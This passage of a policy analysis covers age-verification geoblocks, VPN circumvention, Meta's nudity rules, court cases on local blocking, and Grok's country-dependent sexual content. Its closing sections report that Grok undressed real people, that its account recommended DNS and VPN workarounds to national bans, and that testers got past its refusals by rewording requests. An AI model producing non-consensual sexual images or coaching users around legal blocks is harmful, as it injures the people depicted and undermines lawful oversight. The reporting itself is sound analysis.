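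Lang and colleagues estimated these changes with a synthetic control, a stand-in for the state as it would have been without the law. Suppose that for several years, searches in Virginia had closely followed a blend of half Pennsylvania, a third New Jersey and a sixth Maryland. (These weights are invented.) None of those three states passed a law, so the blend is an estimate of what Virginians would have searched for without one. If searches for Pornhub then drop in Virginia but not in the blend, the gap between the two is the estimated effect. The method works only if the blend would have kept tracking Virginia without the law. The researchers repeated the analysis with many different modelling choices and got similar results.

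In *Unintended Consequences of Age Verification Laws*, Ford (2025), chief economist of the Phoenix Center, an American think tank, compared states week by week. Searches for "VPN" jumped by about 47 per cent in the week Pornhub closed in a state and stayed above normal for about 20 weeks. Searches for "free porn" rose by about 30 per cent and remained roughly 25 per cent higher. Ford's VPN figure is about twice that of Lang and colleagues, but the two are compatible because his is for the peak and theirs is for three months later.

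Searches are weaker evidence than browsing records because they show interest rather than use. A person might search for a VPN once and then use it for years, or read about the options and do nothing. The decline after 20 weeks could therefore mean that people lost interest or that they already had what they needed. Google Trends also reports popularity on a scale from 0 to 100 rather than as a count, so a rise of 47 per cent does not show how many people began using a VPN.

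Using Google Trends to study VPNs has a further problem. Google works out a searcher's state from the IP address, so it counts a Texan using a VPN server in Chicago as someone in Illinois. The Texas data therefore leave out searches people make while using a VPN to get round the block.

Searches may also exaggerate the move to other sites. In the browsing data, time on XVideos rose by about a third and time on XNXX by about a fifth, both well below the 48.1 per cent rise in searches. New visitors probably have to search for a site that its regular users open directly. Lang and colleagues found that searches for these sites closely followed estimates of their traffic between 2020 and 2025, so searches are a fairly safe guide to the direction of the change, though the browsing data are better for judging its size.

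### Whether the blocks work

These numbers can be read as showing that the blocks fail, since 90 of every 100 hours continued somewhere, or as showing that they work by adding inconvenience. A fifth of the time on restricted sites disappeared, even though a VPN costs little or nothing and takes a few minutes to set up.

The figure of 90 hours combines two different failures. Fifty of those hours stayed on sites that never applied a block, so they are evidence of weak enforcement but not much evidence about geoblocks. That share could shrink, because Brown and colleagues' data end in 2024, when XVideos and XNXX faced little risk from American courts. Britain has enforced its rules more forcefully. Ofcom (2026) fined the provider of one site £630,000 in July, and the site now blocks British users. In December it fined four more providers a total of £875,000, and all of their sites have blocked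 Britain too, according to Cybernews' *Ofcom hits porn sites with $1.1M in fines over age verification failures*. If most large sites either check ages or leave, British users will have fewer places to go without a VPN. There seems to be no British browsing study like the American one yet.

Age checks can be weak even on sites that apply them. In *X-rated Compliance Theater*, Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari (2026) surveyed 154 adult sites in four European countries and tested the checks as a determined teenager, an adult who wants privacy and a seller of verified accounts might. They concluded that many checks served more to show compliance than to provide real protection, and that cheap, widely available methods could defeat them. Only one site appears to have detected VPNs. Only two appear to have checked age regardless of location, which gives visitors no reason to disguise where they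 are.

The friction reading also has a problem, because Brown and colleagues sampled only adults. Those who stopped watching were therefore people the laws were not meant to stop. The drop of a fifth is mostly a side effect if the aim is to protect children, but a modest success if the aim is to reduce pornography use among adults, as in Indonesia.

The evidence on children is thin. Adults under 25 were less likely to stop than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, and teenagers may well behave the same way. But viewing on home computers fell more in households with children than in those without, which might mean that some children stopped. Brown and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive. Ofcom figures in Formosa Deportiva's *UK watchdog investigating Pornhub over concerns it can still be accessed* suggest that British children are encountering age checks, but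 don't show how many gave up as a result. The share who had encountered a highly effective check, on any kind of service, rose from 25 to 43 per cent between July 2025 and January 2026. About 8 per cent of children had tried to reach pornography, and half of those had reached a site with checks.

Ford argues that the law does more harm than good. He estimates that about 25 adults watch pornography for every minor in a state who does. If shielding one minor is worth as much as preserving one adult's access, the law must deter minors at more than 25 times the rate at which it deters adults to be worthwhile. If shielding a minor is worth five times as much, the law must still deter minors at more than five times the adult rate. Ford thinks this unlikely because teenagers are good at using VPNs.

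Ford's calculation is useful, but its result depends heavily on how much weight harm to children should get, which he has not measured. He also counts every adult whom Pornhub turned away as a loss caused by the law. In Louisiana, under much the same law, adults could keep using Pornhub by proving their age, so part of the loss elsewhere came from Aylo's decision to leave.

The measurements better fit the view that a geoblock adds friction, which reduces use among people who are only mildly interested but does little to stop anyone determined. A developer that adopts one to obey a local law should expect a large minority of the demand, and perhaps most of it, to get past the block.

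### Making websites answer for VPN users

If people get around the blocks mainly by using VPNs, legislators can try to stop them. Ford noted in November 2025 that a Wisconsin bill would make adult sites block VPNs and that Britain was considering its own restrictions. Utah went furthest with Senate Bill 73, passed in 2026, which makes an adult site responsible for checking everyone who is physically in Utah, even if a VPN makes them appear to be elsewhere. The bill also forbids sites to explain how to use a VPN and puts a 2 per cent tax on their transactions, according to KUER's *Federal judge blocks Utah's VPN update to its online porn age verification* (2026).

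When another legislator asked at a hearing how a site would find out where a VPN user really was, the bill's sponsor, Senator Calvin Musselman, said he did not know, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah VPN law faces federal lawsuit from Pornhub's parent company* (2026). Katie Haas, who runs the state's consumer protection division, was more confident. She pointed to online gambling companies, particularly in Nevada, which already check where their customers are.

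Adult sites could use the same location technology as gambling sites, but bettors already have accounts and expect to identify themselves. A free video site that asked for a precise location would create a record of who watches pornography and where they live.

Rindala Alajaji of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, told Utah Public Radio that sites can recognise some VPN connections but never all. A cautious site might therefore refuse every VPN user or demand identification from everyone, including people who have never been to Utah. In *Court Agrees with EFF*, Alajaji (2026) adds that forcing platforms to detect and block VPNs weakens privacy and security worldwide. Critics told TechRadar that journalists, activists and people hiding from stalkers depend on VPNs (*Federal judge strikes down Utah's controversial VPN age verification rules*). VPN companies,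 which have a commercial interest in the matter, make the same objections.

Aylo sued, and on 24 September 2026 federal judge David Barlow blocked the part of the law about users' actual location while the case continues. Utah's attorney general had argued that the state wanted only a reasonable effort, but the statute does not contain that limit. Barlow held that it made sites liable for every mistake, although no technology can locate every user. He thought the law probably violated the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that stops states from excessively burdening trade across their borders.

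The ruling did not affect the rest of the law. Utah began enforcing its ordinary age checks on 2 November, according to Biometric Update's *Utah separates adult site age checks from blocked VPN provision*. Musselman has conceded that the location rule may have gone too far and might rewrite it, as KSL's *Judge temporarily blocks Utah's new age verification law in Pornhub lawsuit* reports. A version that required only reasonable steps would be more likely to survive in court.

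Indiana tried to reach the same result without a new law. Its investigators opened Pornhub from inside the state through a VPN with a Chicago address, and the state sued Pornhub's owner, Aylo, for letting them in. Judge Patrick Dietrick dismissed the case on 18 November 2026, according to XBIZ's *Aylo Defeats Indiana Lawsuit Over VPN Use to Bypass Age Verification* (2026). He found that Indiana's law does not require sites to defeat VPNs. He also reasoned that Indiana may regulate access by people a site can identify as being in the state, but has no comparable interest in making adults elsewhere prove that they are outside it.

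His reasoning applies well beyond pornography. If a company is liable for every user who hides their location, the only safe option is to treat everyone as if they were in the strictest place it serves. A rule about VPNs can therefore turn a local law into a worldwide standard, even though the legislature meant to regulate only its own residents. However, Dietrick's decision is a trial court's reading of one state's law. Both rulings also rest partly on the American constitution and would not protect a company from a court in Jakarta.

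### What carries over to chatbots

Chatbot services often have more information about their users than Pornhub's free site does. Pornhub located visitors by IP address, but a companion chatbot service can also check a subscriber's account and payment card, which a VPN doesn't change. A service that used these signals would probably lose fewer hours of use to VPNs than the 59 in 100 that Brown and colleagues estimated, though nobody seems to have measured this. The advantage mostly disappears if people can use the chatbot for free without logging in.

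Sites that know more about their users may also face heavier duties. Utah's lawyers argued that a site could cross-check a user's time zone, language, currency and account history, according to Biometric Update's *Utah's VPN age check provision blocked over strict geolocation standard*. Barlow accepted that such clues can narrow down a user's location but not establish it. A subscription chatbot has most of these clues and a free video site has few, so a law that required reasonable efforts could demand more from the chatbot. Such a law would also make mistakes about emigrants and travellers more common.

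Accounts also make it easier to keep a record of an age check. Aylo let verified British users keep logging in after it blocked other users in Britain, and a chatbot company could do the same. It might also rely on Apple's age check, without ever seeing a user's passport. But Ofcom's investigation suggests that the company would have to test Apple's check for itself.

It is harder to predict how many chatbot users would move to another service. Pornhub's visitors could switch easily because free video sites are much alike. Someone who wants a single erotic story can switch easily too, by finding another chatbot or downloading an open-weight model. But someone who has talked to the same companion for months would lose that history by switching, so they have more reason to get around the block instead.

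Blocking erotica in general-purpose AI assistants could stop a larger share of use than Pornhub's block did. Most people use these assistants for other things, and many who would occasionally ask for an erotic story might not bother with a VPN to get one.

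## Social media and search: one nudity rule, local blocking

Almost everything on Pornhub is sexual, so Aylo had to block a whole state or check every visitor there. Most material on Facebook, X or Google has nothing to do with sex, and these companies can act on a single post or search result. Each has long applied its own rules on sexual content worldwide while also hiding particular items in countries where they are illegal. Both options are also open to an AI developer.

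### Meta's worldwide rule

Facebook's early rule on nudity depended on anatomy. In December 2008, mothers protested the company's removal of breastfeeding photographs. A spokesman replied that Facebook left most such pictures alone but could remove any that showed a "fully exposed breast", meaning one with the nipple or areola visible, according to Digital Trends' *Facebook Users Protest Breastfeeding Policy*. Moderators in different countries can apply such a test consistently even if they disagree about what is indecent, but it takes no account of why someone posted the picture.

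Facebook dealt with this problem by adding exceptions, usually after protests. In 2013, about 20,000 people signed a petition asking it to allow photographs of mastectomy scars, and by 2016 its rules allowed them, according to Global Voices' *Nude Photos of Australian Aboriginal Women Trigger Facebook Account Suspensions* (2016). In 2014, Facebook also stopped treating a visible nipple as a reason to remove pictures of women breastfeeding. It made that change quietly, and HuffPost learned of it from company spokespeople.

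None of these exceptions helped Celeste Liddle, an Arrernte writer and activist from Australia. In March 2016 she shared a speech she had given for International Women's Day. The news site New Matilda had illustrated it with a photograph of Aboriginal women, bare-chested and painted for ceremony, at a public protest in 2010. Facebook suspended her account. The company said that some people "may be sensitive to this type of content", particularly because of cultural background or age, and that it needed uniform rules because it had so many users. It suggested that people share the speech without the photograph.

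Facebook soon banned Liddle again, for seven days, according to New Matilda's *Facebook Hands Celeste Liddle A Third Ban*. Yet Facebook had reviewed and left up a picture of a naked woman cycling at the Burning Man festival in Nevada, with a nipple visible. New Matilda was not neutral, since Facebook had suspended its publisher too. But if its account is right, Facebook was not applying even the anatomical test consistently. New Matilda's *It's Official* (2017) put the final count at seven bans in a month.

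Facebook justified the rule by citing its audience's cultural sensitivities, but the picture it removed in this case showed something ordinary in the women's own culture. Critics accused the company of cultural ignorance, an early form of the charge that a worldwide nudity rule exports American morals.

### What the Oversight Board decided

Facebook, now Meta, set up the Oversight Board to review its moderation decisions. The company must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts. It must respond to the Board's policy recommendations but can reject them.

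One of the Board's first cases came from Brazil. In October 2020, an Instagram user posted eight photographs of breast cancer symptoms for an awareness campaign, five of them with visible nipples. The rule expressly allowed such pictures, but a classifier, software trained to detect nudity, removed the post. It had failed to recognise the words "breast cancer" in Portuguese on the image, according to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*. Facebook restored the post in early December, more than a month after the campaign ended, and argued that the Board had nothing left to decide.

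The Board ruled against the company anyway on 28 January 2021, according to Meta's *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity*. It reasoned that removing public-interest information without cause could never be proportionate. It also thought that automated mistakes would mainly affect women, because the rule treats male and female nipples differently. It asked Facebook to get better at detecting text in images and to let users appeal automated decisions to a person.

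Meta did the first of these. Its *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that in 30 days of early 2023, the improved software helped send human reviewers 2,500 posts that it would previously have removed. Meta declined to guarantee users an appeal to a human reviewer, and the Oversight Board complained about this in a later case. The Brazilian case is also a warning to AI developers that a rule with the same wording everywhere can still be stricter for people whose language the software reads badly.

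The Oversight Board addressed the nudity rule itself in *Gender identity and nudity* (2023). An American couple who identify as transgender and non-binary had posted two bare-chested pictures on Instagram, with their nipples covered, to raise money for one partner's chest surgery. Meta removed both for sexual solicitation, apparently because they showed breasts and linked to a fundraising page. It admitted the mistake once the Board took the case.

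By then, moderators were applying the exceptions using at least 18 further pieces of internal guidance about nipples. They had to judge a person's sex, then their gender identity, and sometimes how much surgical scarring was visible. The same picture could be forbidden if a woman posted it but allowed if the person in it identified as non-binary. The Board called the rule unworkable. It noted that Instagram had reversed 21 per cent of the nudity removals that users appealed in the second quarter of 2022. The error rate for all removals may be lower, because people presumably appeal when they think they have a good case.

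The Board recommended clear criteria that did not discriminate by sex or gender. Its members disagreed about what this required. Some wanted one rule for all bodies. Others doubted that Meta could protect women from non-consensual images without treating female nudity differently, or thought that human rights law permitted the distinction.

Meta also told the Board that it ultimately based the policy on privacy, consent and the risk of exploitation. It said it did not rely on public morals, because moral standards on nudity "differ so widely across cultures" that it could not apply them at scale. This is hard to reconcile with the public version of the rule, which still begins by mentioning people whose cultural background makes them sensitive to nudity.

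Meta agreed to carry out the main recommendation only in part, through an internal review. It explained in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing A Photo* that it had already revised the rule more than 13 times in five years. Many of the details the Board found confusing came from those revisions, which tried to recognise medical, artistic and political nudity. Meta also argued that allowing all nudity would make it easier to share intimate images without consent, and that women and non-binary people would suffer most.

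### An exception that depends on culture

The problem in Liddle's case reached the Oversight Board nine years later. The Board's *Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* (2025) covers four posts, and Meta's treatment of each depended a good deal on who had posted it. Meta removed a photograph and a video of Himba people in Namibia, which ordinary users had shared. It left up a Brazilian political party's picture of Yanomami women and a German newspaper's picture of a Karo woman from Ethiopia. Both accounts were in a programme that gives certain users extra layers of review.

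Meta had an unpublished exception for indigenous nudity. Its regional teams would advise on whether a group considered the nudity socially acceptable, and other staff would check for risks to the people shown. Ordinary moderators could not apply the exception and had no instructions to pass posts to the people who could.

The Board ordered Meta to restore the Himba posts. A majority also told Meta to remove the newspaper's picture, because the article was about Mayan parenting and misrepresented the Karo woman pictured. The Board asked Meta to publish the exception. Meta said in *Posts Containing Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* (2025) that it would explore doing so, but the rule still did not mention the exception in late October 2026.

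Under this exception, Meta considers the customs of the people in the picture rather than the viewer's location, so a post that qualifies stays up for everyone, even in countries where such pictures cause offence. A chatbot developer could not easily apply the same test to erotica about invented people, who have only the customs the user gives them.

### What the rule says now

Meta's *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity* states that the company has "the same policies around the world". The current version covers photographs and AI-generated images, whether or not they look real, and treats them more strictly than paintings.

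| Image | What Meta does |
|---|---|
| AI-generated picture of explicit sex between invented adults | Removes it for everyone |
| Photograph of a painting that shows sex | Shows it to adults only |
| Scene from recognised fiction that implies sex | Shows it to adults only |
| Breastfeeding or a protest, with a visible nipple | Allows it |
| Mastectomy picture with a visible nipple | Allows it with a warning label |

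Meta says it removes sexual imagery by default in case the people shown are underage or did not consent, which may explain the difference between the first two rows. A moderator can't always tell a generated picture from a photograph, but is unlikely to mistake an oil painting for one. This reasoning is weaker for generated cartoons, which the rule also forbids.

The rule also bans extended audio of sexual activity, but it no longer covers writing. Earlier versions prohibited sexually explicit language that went beyond a mere mention, except in humour, satire or education. By 2023 Meta covered such language in its separate rule on sexual solicitation.

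Meta's rule for advertisements is stricter. The advertising version of *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity* forbids even sexually suggestive poses, citing the "varying cultural sensitivities" of people in different countries. Meta applies this rule to all advertisers, although they already choose where their advertisements appear and could have been allowed to run different pictures in different countries. The rule resembles a strictest-country standard, but Meta doesn't tie it to any particular country's law.

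### How platforms hide a post in one country

Until 2012, Twitter could remove a post only for the whole world. In January of that year it announced that it could now withhold a post or an account in a single country and leave it visible elsewhere. It first used this power in October 2012, when it hid the account of a banned neo-Nazi group from users in Germany at the request of the German police. Meta and Google have similar systems, and the process usually goes like this:

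1. A court, regulator or police force sends the platform a demand that lists particular items and the law they break.
2. The platform checks the items against its own rules. If an item breaks them, the platform removes it everywhere, and local law no longer matters.
3. If the item is within the rules, the company's lawyers examine the demand. They may reject it, ask for a narrower one or challenge it in court.
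4. If they accept it, the platform marks the item as unavailable in that country, and its servers stop sending it to users who appear to be there.
5. The platform tells the person who posted the item, unless the law forbids this, and shows local visitors a notice in its place.

Twitter's first version of local blocking was easy to get round. It estimated a user's country from the IP address but let users correct it in their settings. Someone in Germany could therefore read the blocked neo-Nazi account without a VPN by picking another country from a menu.

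Twitter also used to send copies of many demands to Lumen, a public archive at Harvard, so that researchers could see what governments had asked for. It stopped in April 2023, about six months after Elon Musk bought the company, which he later renamed X. Users can still see that a post is missing, but it is harder for outsiders to judge whether the demand was reasonable.

X received 72,703 government requests to remove content in the first half of 2024, according to its transparency report, and acted on about 71 per cent of them. That total does not show how many requests concerned sex. Twitter's report for the first half of 2021 gives more detail. Japan sent the most legal demands in that period, 43 per cent of 43,387, and Twitter said that these mainly concerned drugs, obscenity and money lending, but did not give a separate figure for obscenity. The other large senders were Russia, Turkey,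 India and South Korea, where many of the disputes were about political speech.

Sexual content probably plays a smaller part in Meta's local blocks because its worldwide rule removes most of it first. In the second half of 2020, Meta restricted 42,606 items under local law. In the same period, Facebook took action against tens of millions of items for adult nudity and sexual activity under its own rule. These figures are old, but they illustrate how a strict worldwide standard leaves little sexual content to block locally. Meta's country summaries occasionally mention sex. Those for Pakistan, for example, have listed obscenity alongside blasphemy.

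X permits sexual content that adults made consensually, so it relies more on local blocks. In June 2024, soon after X added this permission to its written rules, Indonesia's communications minister threatened to block the whole platform. A country that bans all pornography has little reason to accept a system in which officials must find and report each item. An AI developer that allows erotica by default could face the same threat.

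### What courts have required

Local blocking is useful to a company only if courts accept it, and it always fails to block some people. Three courts have considered whether a company must do more. All three cases depended on how much one country may demand of a service used worldwide, though none involved erotica.

**LICRA v. Yahoo** concerned Nazi memorabilia on Yahoo's American auction site. French law forbids displaying such objects for sale, but people in France could view them there. Two French groups, the anti-racism league LICRA and a Jewish students' union, sued in Paris in 2000. The court held that it could make an American company keep French users away from material that was legal in the United States, because the display caused harm in France. In May it ordered Yahoo to make access from France impossible.

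Yahoo replied that it could not tell where its visitors were, so the judge, Jean-Jacques Gomez, appointed three experts. They estimated that Yahoo could identify about 70 per cent of users in France from their IP addresses. Many of the others were customers of AOL, whose network made them appear to be in Virginia. Two of the experts thought that asking the remaining users to declare their location would raise the figure to nearly 90 per cent. The third, Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, objected that people could lie and might consider the request an invasion of privacy.

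Gomez thought this was good enough, noting that Yahoo already showed French visitors advertisements in French, so it evidently had some idea where they were. In November 2000 he gave Yahoo three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs a day. Yahoo then banned Nazi items from its auctions worldwide, but denied that the order was the reason. It also asked American courts to declare the order unenforceable and won at first, but an appeals court dismissed the case in 2006 without settling the free-speech question.

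The French order required only a local block, but the company responded with a worldwide ban. Facing daily fines, it may have seen little point in a block that missed 10 to 30 per cent of French users. That reason is weaker now that location databases rarely get the country wrong, at least for people without a VPN.

**Google v. CNIL** concerned the right of people in the European Union to have certain links removed from search results for their names. Google removed these links from its European sites, such as google.fr, but not from google.com. CNIL, the French privacy regulator, wanted them removed from all Google sites and fined the company €100,000 in 2016. Google offered to hide the links on all its sites from users who appeared to be in the complainant's country, but CNIL considered this inadequate. A French court asked the EU Court of Justice whether European law required worldwide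 removal.

In September 2019 the Court ruled that EU law did not require Google to remove the links worldwide. Many countries outside the EU do not recognise a right to have such links removed, or they balance privacy against the public's access to information differently. The Court found no sign that European legislators had meant to impose their balance on those countries. Google had to remove the links on its versions for all the member states, and to prevent or at least seriously discourage people in the EU from reaching them by searching for the person's name. The Court accepted that some determined users would get through.

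The Court added that EU law does not forbid worldwide removal either. A national authority may order it after weighing privacy against freedom of information under its own standards. France's highest administrative court annulled the fine in 2020 because French legislators had not given CNIL the power to order worldwide removal.

**eSafety Commissioner v. X Corp** dealt directly with VPNs. In April 2024 a teenager stabbed a bishop during a livestreamed service in Sydney. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, ordered X to remove 65 posts containing the video. X hid them from users in Australia. The regulator argued that this was not enough because about a quarter of Australians used VPNs, and it obtained a temporary order requiring X to hide the posts from everyone.

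Under the Australian statute, a company must take "all reasonable steps" to remove the material, and material counts as removed only when no user in Australia can reach it. Read literally, this favoured the regulator, since only worldwide removal would be sure to keep a video from Australians with VPNs. But on 13 May, Justice Geoffrey Kennett refused to extend the temporary order. He held that "reasonable" had to take account of the comity of nations, the respect that countries owe to each other's authority. The regulator's reading would have let an Australian official decide what people in every other country could see on X. He also thought an American court would very likely refuse to enforce such an order.

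The regulator dropped the case in June 2024, before a full trial, so Kennett's ruling is persuasive but provisional. Australia's regulator has since become stricter about VPNs. The American judges who later refused to hold Pornhub responsible for VPN users were similarly worried about effects outside the state.

Some courts have allowed worldwide removal when the content harmed a particular person or business. In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order that Google remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide, because the company was selling products based on a rival's trade secrets. In October 2019, nine days after *Google v. CNIL*, the EU Court of Justice held that European law lets national courts order Facebook to remove defamatory posts worldwide, within the limits of international law. A victim of non-consensual intimate images could make a similar argument, since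 the harm continues wherever the pictures remain visible. It would be much harder to argue that letting a person in Houston read a story about fictional adults harms someone in Jakarta.

### Hiding a post and declining to write one

These cases are an imperfect guide for AI developers because a platform hides someone else's post, which stays visible elsewhere, while a model declines to write something for one person.

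When X withholds a post in Germany, its author loses German readers, and those readers lose access to something that already exists. A chatbot's refusal to write an erotic story in Jakarta directly affects only the user who asked for it, and people in Houston can still request the same story. A local refusal therefore raises none of the concerns about comity that troubled Kennett. An Indonesian court would raise them if it ordered the developer to stop its chatbot from writing erotica for anyone in the world.

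Meta's reasons for its worldwide rule also apply less well to private text. People scrolling through Instagram may come across nudity they didn't want to see, but someone who asks a chatbot for an explicit story has chosen to read it. Invented characters also have no privacy to violate. Because these problems mostly don't arise with written erotica, a developer has less reason to copy Meta's rule for it. The rule is a stronger precedent for realistic pictures, because a user can share one outside the chat and pass it off as a photograph of a real person.

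The procedure is harder to apply to AI models. A legal demand identifies an existing post that a lawyer can read, whereas a model has to apply the law to a story that hasn't been written yet. The developer must turn a statute into a general instruction, and no lawyer will check each refusal. Models often refuse harmless sexual questions when a prompt mentions a court, so mistakes are likely. A country's officials may also never send a demand, in which case the developer has to decide how cautious to be.

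Users will find such mistakes hard to detect. A withheld post is replaced by a notice that names the country, but a chatbot may say only that it can't help, so the user can't tell whether the reason is local law, company policy or an error. A developer could follow the platforms' practice by stating when a refusal depends on the user's country and publishing each country's rule. Counting refusals would be less informative, because people stop asking once they learn they will be refused.

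A developer also has a weaker defense in court than a platform, because its own system produced the story, while X can say that it only carried someone else's post. British law already treats generated pornographic images as the service's own content.

When a user shares an AI-generated picture on a social network, the network can hide it in one country like any other post. Grok can publish pictures directly on X, and the two have the same owner, so X can stop the model from making a picture, hide the finished post, or do both.

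## Grok: sexual content that changes by country

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI (now called SpaceXAI), is the clearest example so far of a large AI service whose sexual content depends on the user's country. People can use it inside X, where its account replies publicly to posts, or on a separate website and app. xAI built Grok to produce erotica about fictional adults. In late 2025, users also got it to undress real people in photographs, and the response to that abuse led to new rules for both kinds of content.

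### The stated policy

xAI added Grok's sexual features in the summer of 2025. Its companions are animated characters that users can talk to, and the best known, Ani, is a young woman drawn in the style of Japanese cartoons. The characters could flirt, undress to lingerie and take part in sexualised dialogue, according to Storyboard18's *Grok NSFW backlash reignites debate over how far AI chatbots should go*. In August the company released Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy" mode. Paying subscribers with iPhones could use it to make 15-second videos that included partial female nudity, as MediaPost's *xAI Invites Grok Users To Create Not-Safe-For-Work Videos In Seconds* reports.

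Storyboard18 notes that app downloads and in-app spending jumped after xAI introduced these features. By June 2026, adult uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic, according to a report that Bell (2026) covers in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*. xAI therefore has more to lose from blocking erotica than a company whose users mostly want other things.

Musk described the rule for this content in a post on X on 14 January 2026, at the height of the scandal over images of real people. He had challenged users to break Grok's image moderation, and he posted the rule as they tried. The Hans India's *X Curbs Grok's Bikini Edits on Real People* quotes him as saying that with the NSFW ("not safe for work") setting on, Grok should allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans (not real ones)", consistent with R-rated films on Apple TV. Srivastava (2026),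 in *Elon Musk's xAI Blocks Grok AI from Editing Real People*, reports that Musk called this "the de facto standard in America" and said it would vary elsewhere with national law, "on a country by country basis".

The American standard in this post is a film industry convention. The Motion Picture Association, the big studios' trade body, gives out R ratings under a voluntary scheme, and cinemas admit under-17s to R-rated films if they come with a parent. American law lets adults see far more explicit material. Musk's rule therefore combines a default from American cinema with adjustments for each country's law.

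The post covers pictures but not stories or conversations with Ani. It does not make clear whether Grok would show more than bare breasts in countries that allow hardcore pornography, or whether the rule could only become stricter. xAI does not seem to have published a list of its rules by country. In March, Musk again compared Grok Imagine with R-rated films, according to the entertainment site Netflix Junkie's *Elon Musk's Grok Is at Par With 'R-Rated' Movie Standards*.

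xAI already banned pornographic depictions of real people worldwide, but it did not enforce the ban effectively. Atlas Cloud's *Grok XAI NSFW Image Policy in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, quotes the 2025 version of xAI's acceptable use policy, which forbade users to depict "likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner".

### How Grok came to undress real people

Just before Christmas 2025, X added a button that let users edit any image on the platform with Grok, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*. Some used it to undress people in images. Others replied to a woman's photograph with an instruction to Grok's account, which then publicly posted the altered picture. Fortune (2026) reported that Grok still carried out requests such as "put her in a transparent bikini" on 6 January.

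AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, measured what Grok was producing. Its researcher Paul Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January, and the analysis covered more than 20,000 images that Grok had generated. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* gives the main results:

- 53 per cent of the images contained people in "minimal attire";
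- 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women;
- 2 per cent of the images showed people who looked 18 or younger;
- 6 per cent showed public figures, about a third of them political.

On these figures, the sample held at least 10,000 images of people in very little clothing. It is harder to tell how many of them had a victim, because "minimal attire" includes ordinary bikinis and does not separate real people from invented ones, or people who consented from those who did not. Google's Gemini model estimated ages from appearance, and its youngest group included 18-year-olds, who are adults. The sample also missed everything people made privately on Grok's own website. It is good evidence that making sexualised pictures, mostly of women, had become a main use of Grok on X, but it does not show how many of the pictures were crimes.

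Estimates of the total are rougher. TechSpot cites 6,700 sexualised images an hour, which would come to nearly 1.8 million over 11 days. Newsit's *Το Grok συνεχίζει να δημιουργεί AI σεξουαλικές φωτογραφίες πραγματικών προσώπων και παιδιών* reports millions over 11 days, including more than 23,000 sexual images of children. The number for children comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that extrapolated it from a sample, so the true number could be considerably higher or lower.

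xAI's first response was to charge for the feature. From 9 January, Grok told users on X that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images. The company reasoned that it could identify a subscriber from a payment card, but the standalone app still made pictures for anyone, as Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) pointed out. Even on X, the limit stopped only requests that people made by replying to Grok in public. TechSpot found that free users could still edit images on the desktop site or by holding a finger on a picture in the app.

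### The blocks in South-East Asia

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did the same a day later. According to Sega's *Илон Мъск бе принуден да сложи юзди на Grok*, the Philippines announced its own block that week, and Renato Paraiso, head of the country's cybercrime centre, promised it "by tonight".

Sources differ on the reasons for the bans. SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) reports that Indonesia and Malaysia both said pornographic material was unacceptable. Srivastava attributes the bans to complaints that Grok had altered people's photographs without their consent. Both reasons probably played a part. xAI could address the objection to undressing real people by removing the editing tool, but to address the objection to pornography it would also have to switch off the spicy mode and Ani for users in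 those countries.

The blocks covered Grok's website and app, but not X. Grok's public replies on X, which had caused most of the outrage, therefore remained available in both countries, while people who used the app for other purposes lost access. Social Media Today noted at the time that Indonesia was still seeking to limit Grok's use on X.

Malaysian users could easily get Grok back. The block worked through the domain name system (DNS), the directory that turns a website's name into a network address. Malaysian internet providers stopped giving out Grok's address, but users could switch to a foreign DNS service in a minute or so, or use a VPN. Grok's account on X recommended both methods to people who asked about the ban. Ofcom would not accept a provider recommending workarounds to British users it blocks, but Malaysia had imposed this block itself, and xAI had not promised to uphold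 it.

### What X announced on 14 January

By mid-January Ofcom had opened a formal investigation, California's attorney general had announced another, and three Democratic senators had asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. On the day of Musk's post about R-rated films, X's safety team announced new limits on images of real people. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* distinguishes the two main limits, which many headlines treated as one. The table compares them with Musk's rule for fictional adults.

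| Request to Grok on X | Rule | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a real person's photograph to show revealing clothing | Forbidden, even for subscribers | Everywhere |
| Generate an image of a real person in a bikini, underwear or similar | Geoblocked | Only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal" |
| Generate a bare-breasted picture of an invented adult | Allowed with the NSFW setting on | United States, with variations elsewhere |

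X now had a worldwide minimum for edits of photographs, but its policy on new images of the same people varied by country. The principle behind that division is hard to find. A woman whose colleagues are sharing a realistic picture of her in her underwear is unlikely to care much whether Grok altered a photograph or generated the whole image. X most likely divided its policy this way because edits had caused the scandal and it wanted to concede as little as possible beyond them.

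X did not list the countries it meant. Britain was one, and TechSpot reports that X cited a British law against creating non-consensual intimate images. That offence came into force on 6 February, three weeks after X acted. Users in Britain who asked for such a picture saw a message that began "Unfortunately I can't generate" and did not mention the country.

The Washington Times (2026) noted that the announcement did not cover Grok's separate website. Ofcom later said that xAI had also blocked images of real people in revealing clothes on the website at about the same time.

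### What testers found

Journalists began checking the next day. The Associated Press reported on PBS that free users on X could still edit images with the "Edit image" button, and that the standalone site and app also remained open. Reporters from The Washington Times could still edit pictures on X that afternoon.

The Verge tested Grok from Britain, where the geoblock was supposed to apply. Grok refused plain instructions such as "remove her clothes" but accepted "show me her cleavage" and a request for a crop top and low-rise shorts. Some of the results looked much like the forbidden bikini pictures, according to The Hans India. Grok's website sometimes asked for a year of birth but accepted any adult answer without proof. In a later test, a male journalist from The Verge easily got Grok to undress him, and the website did not even require an account, Newsit reports.

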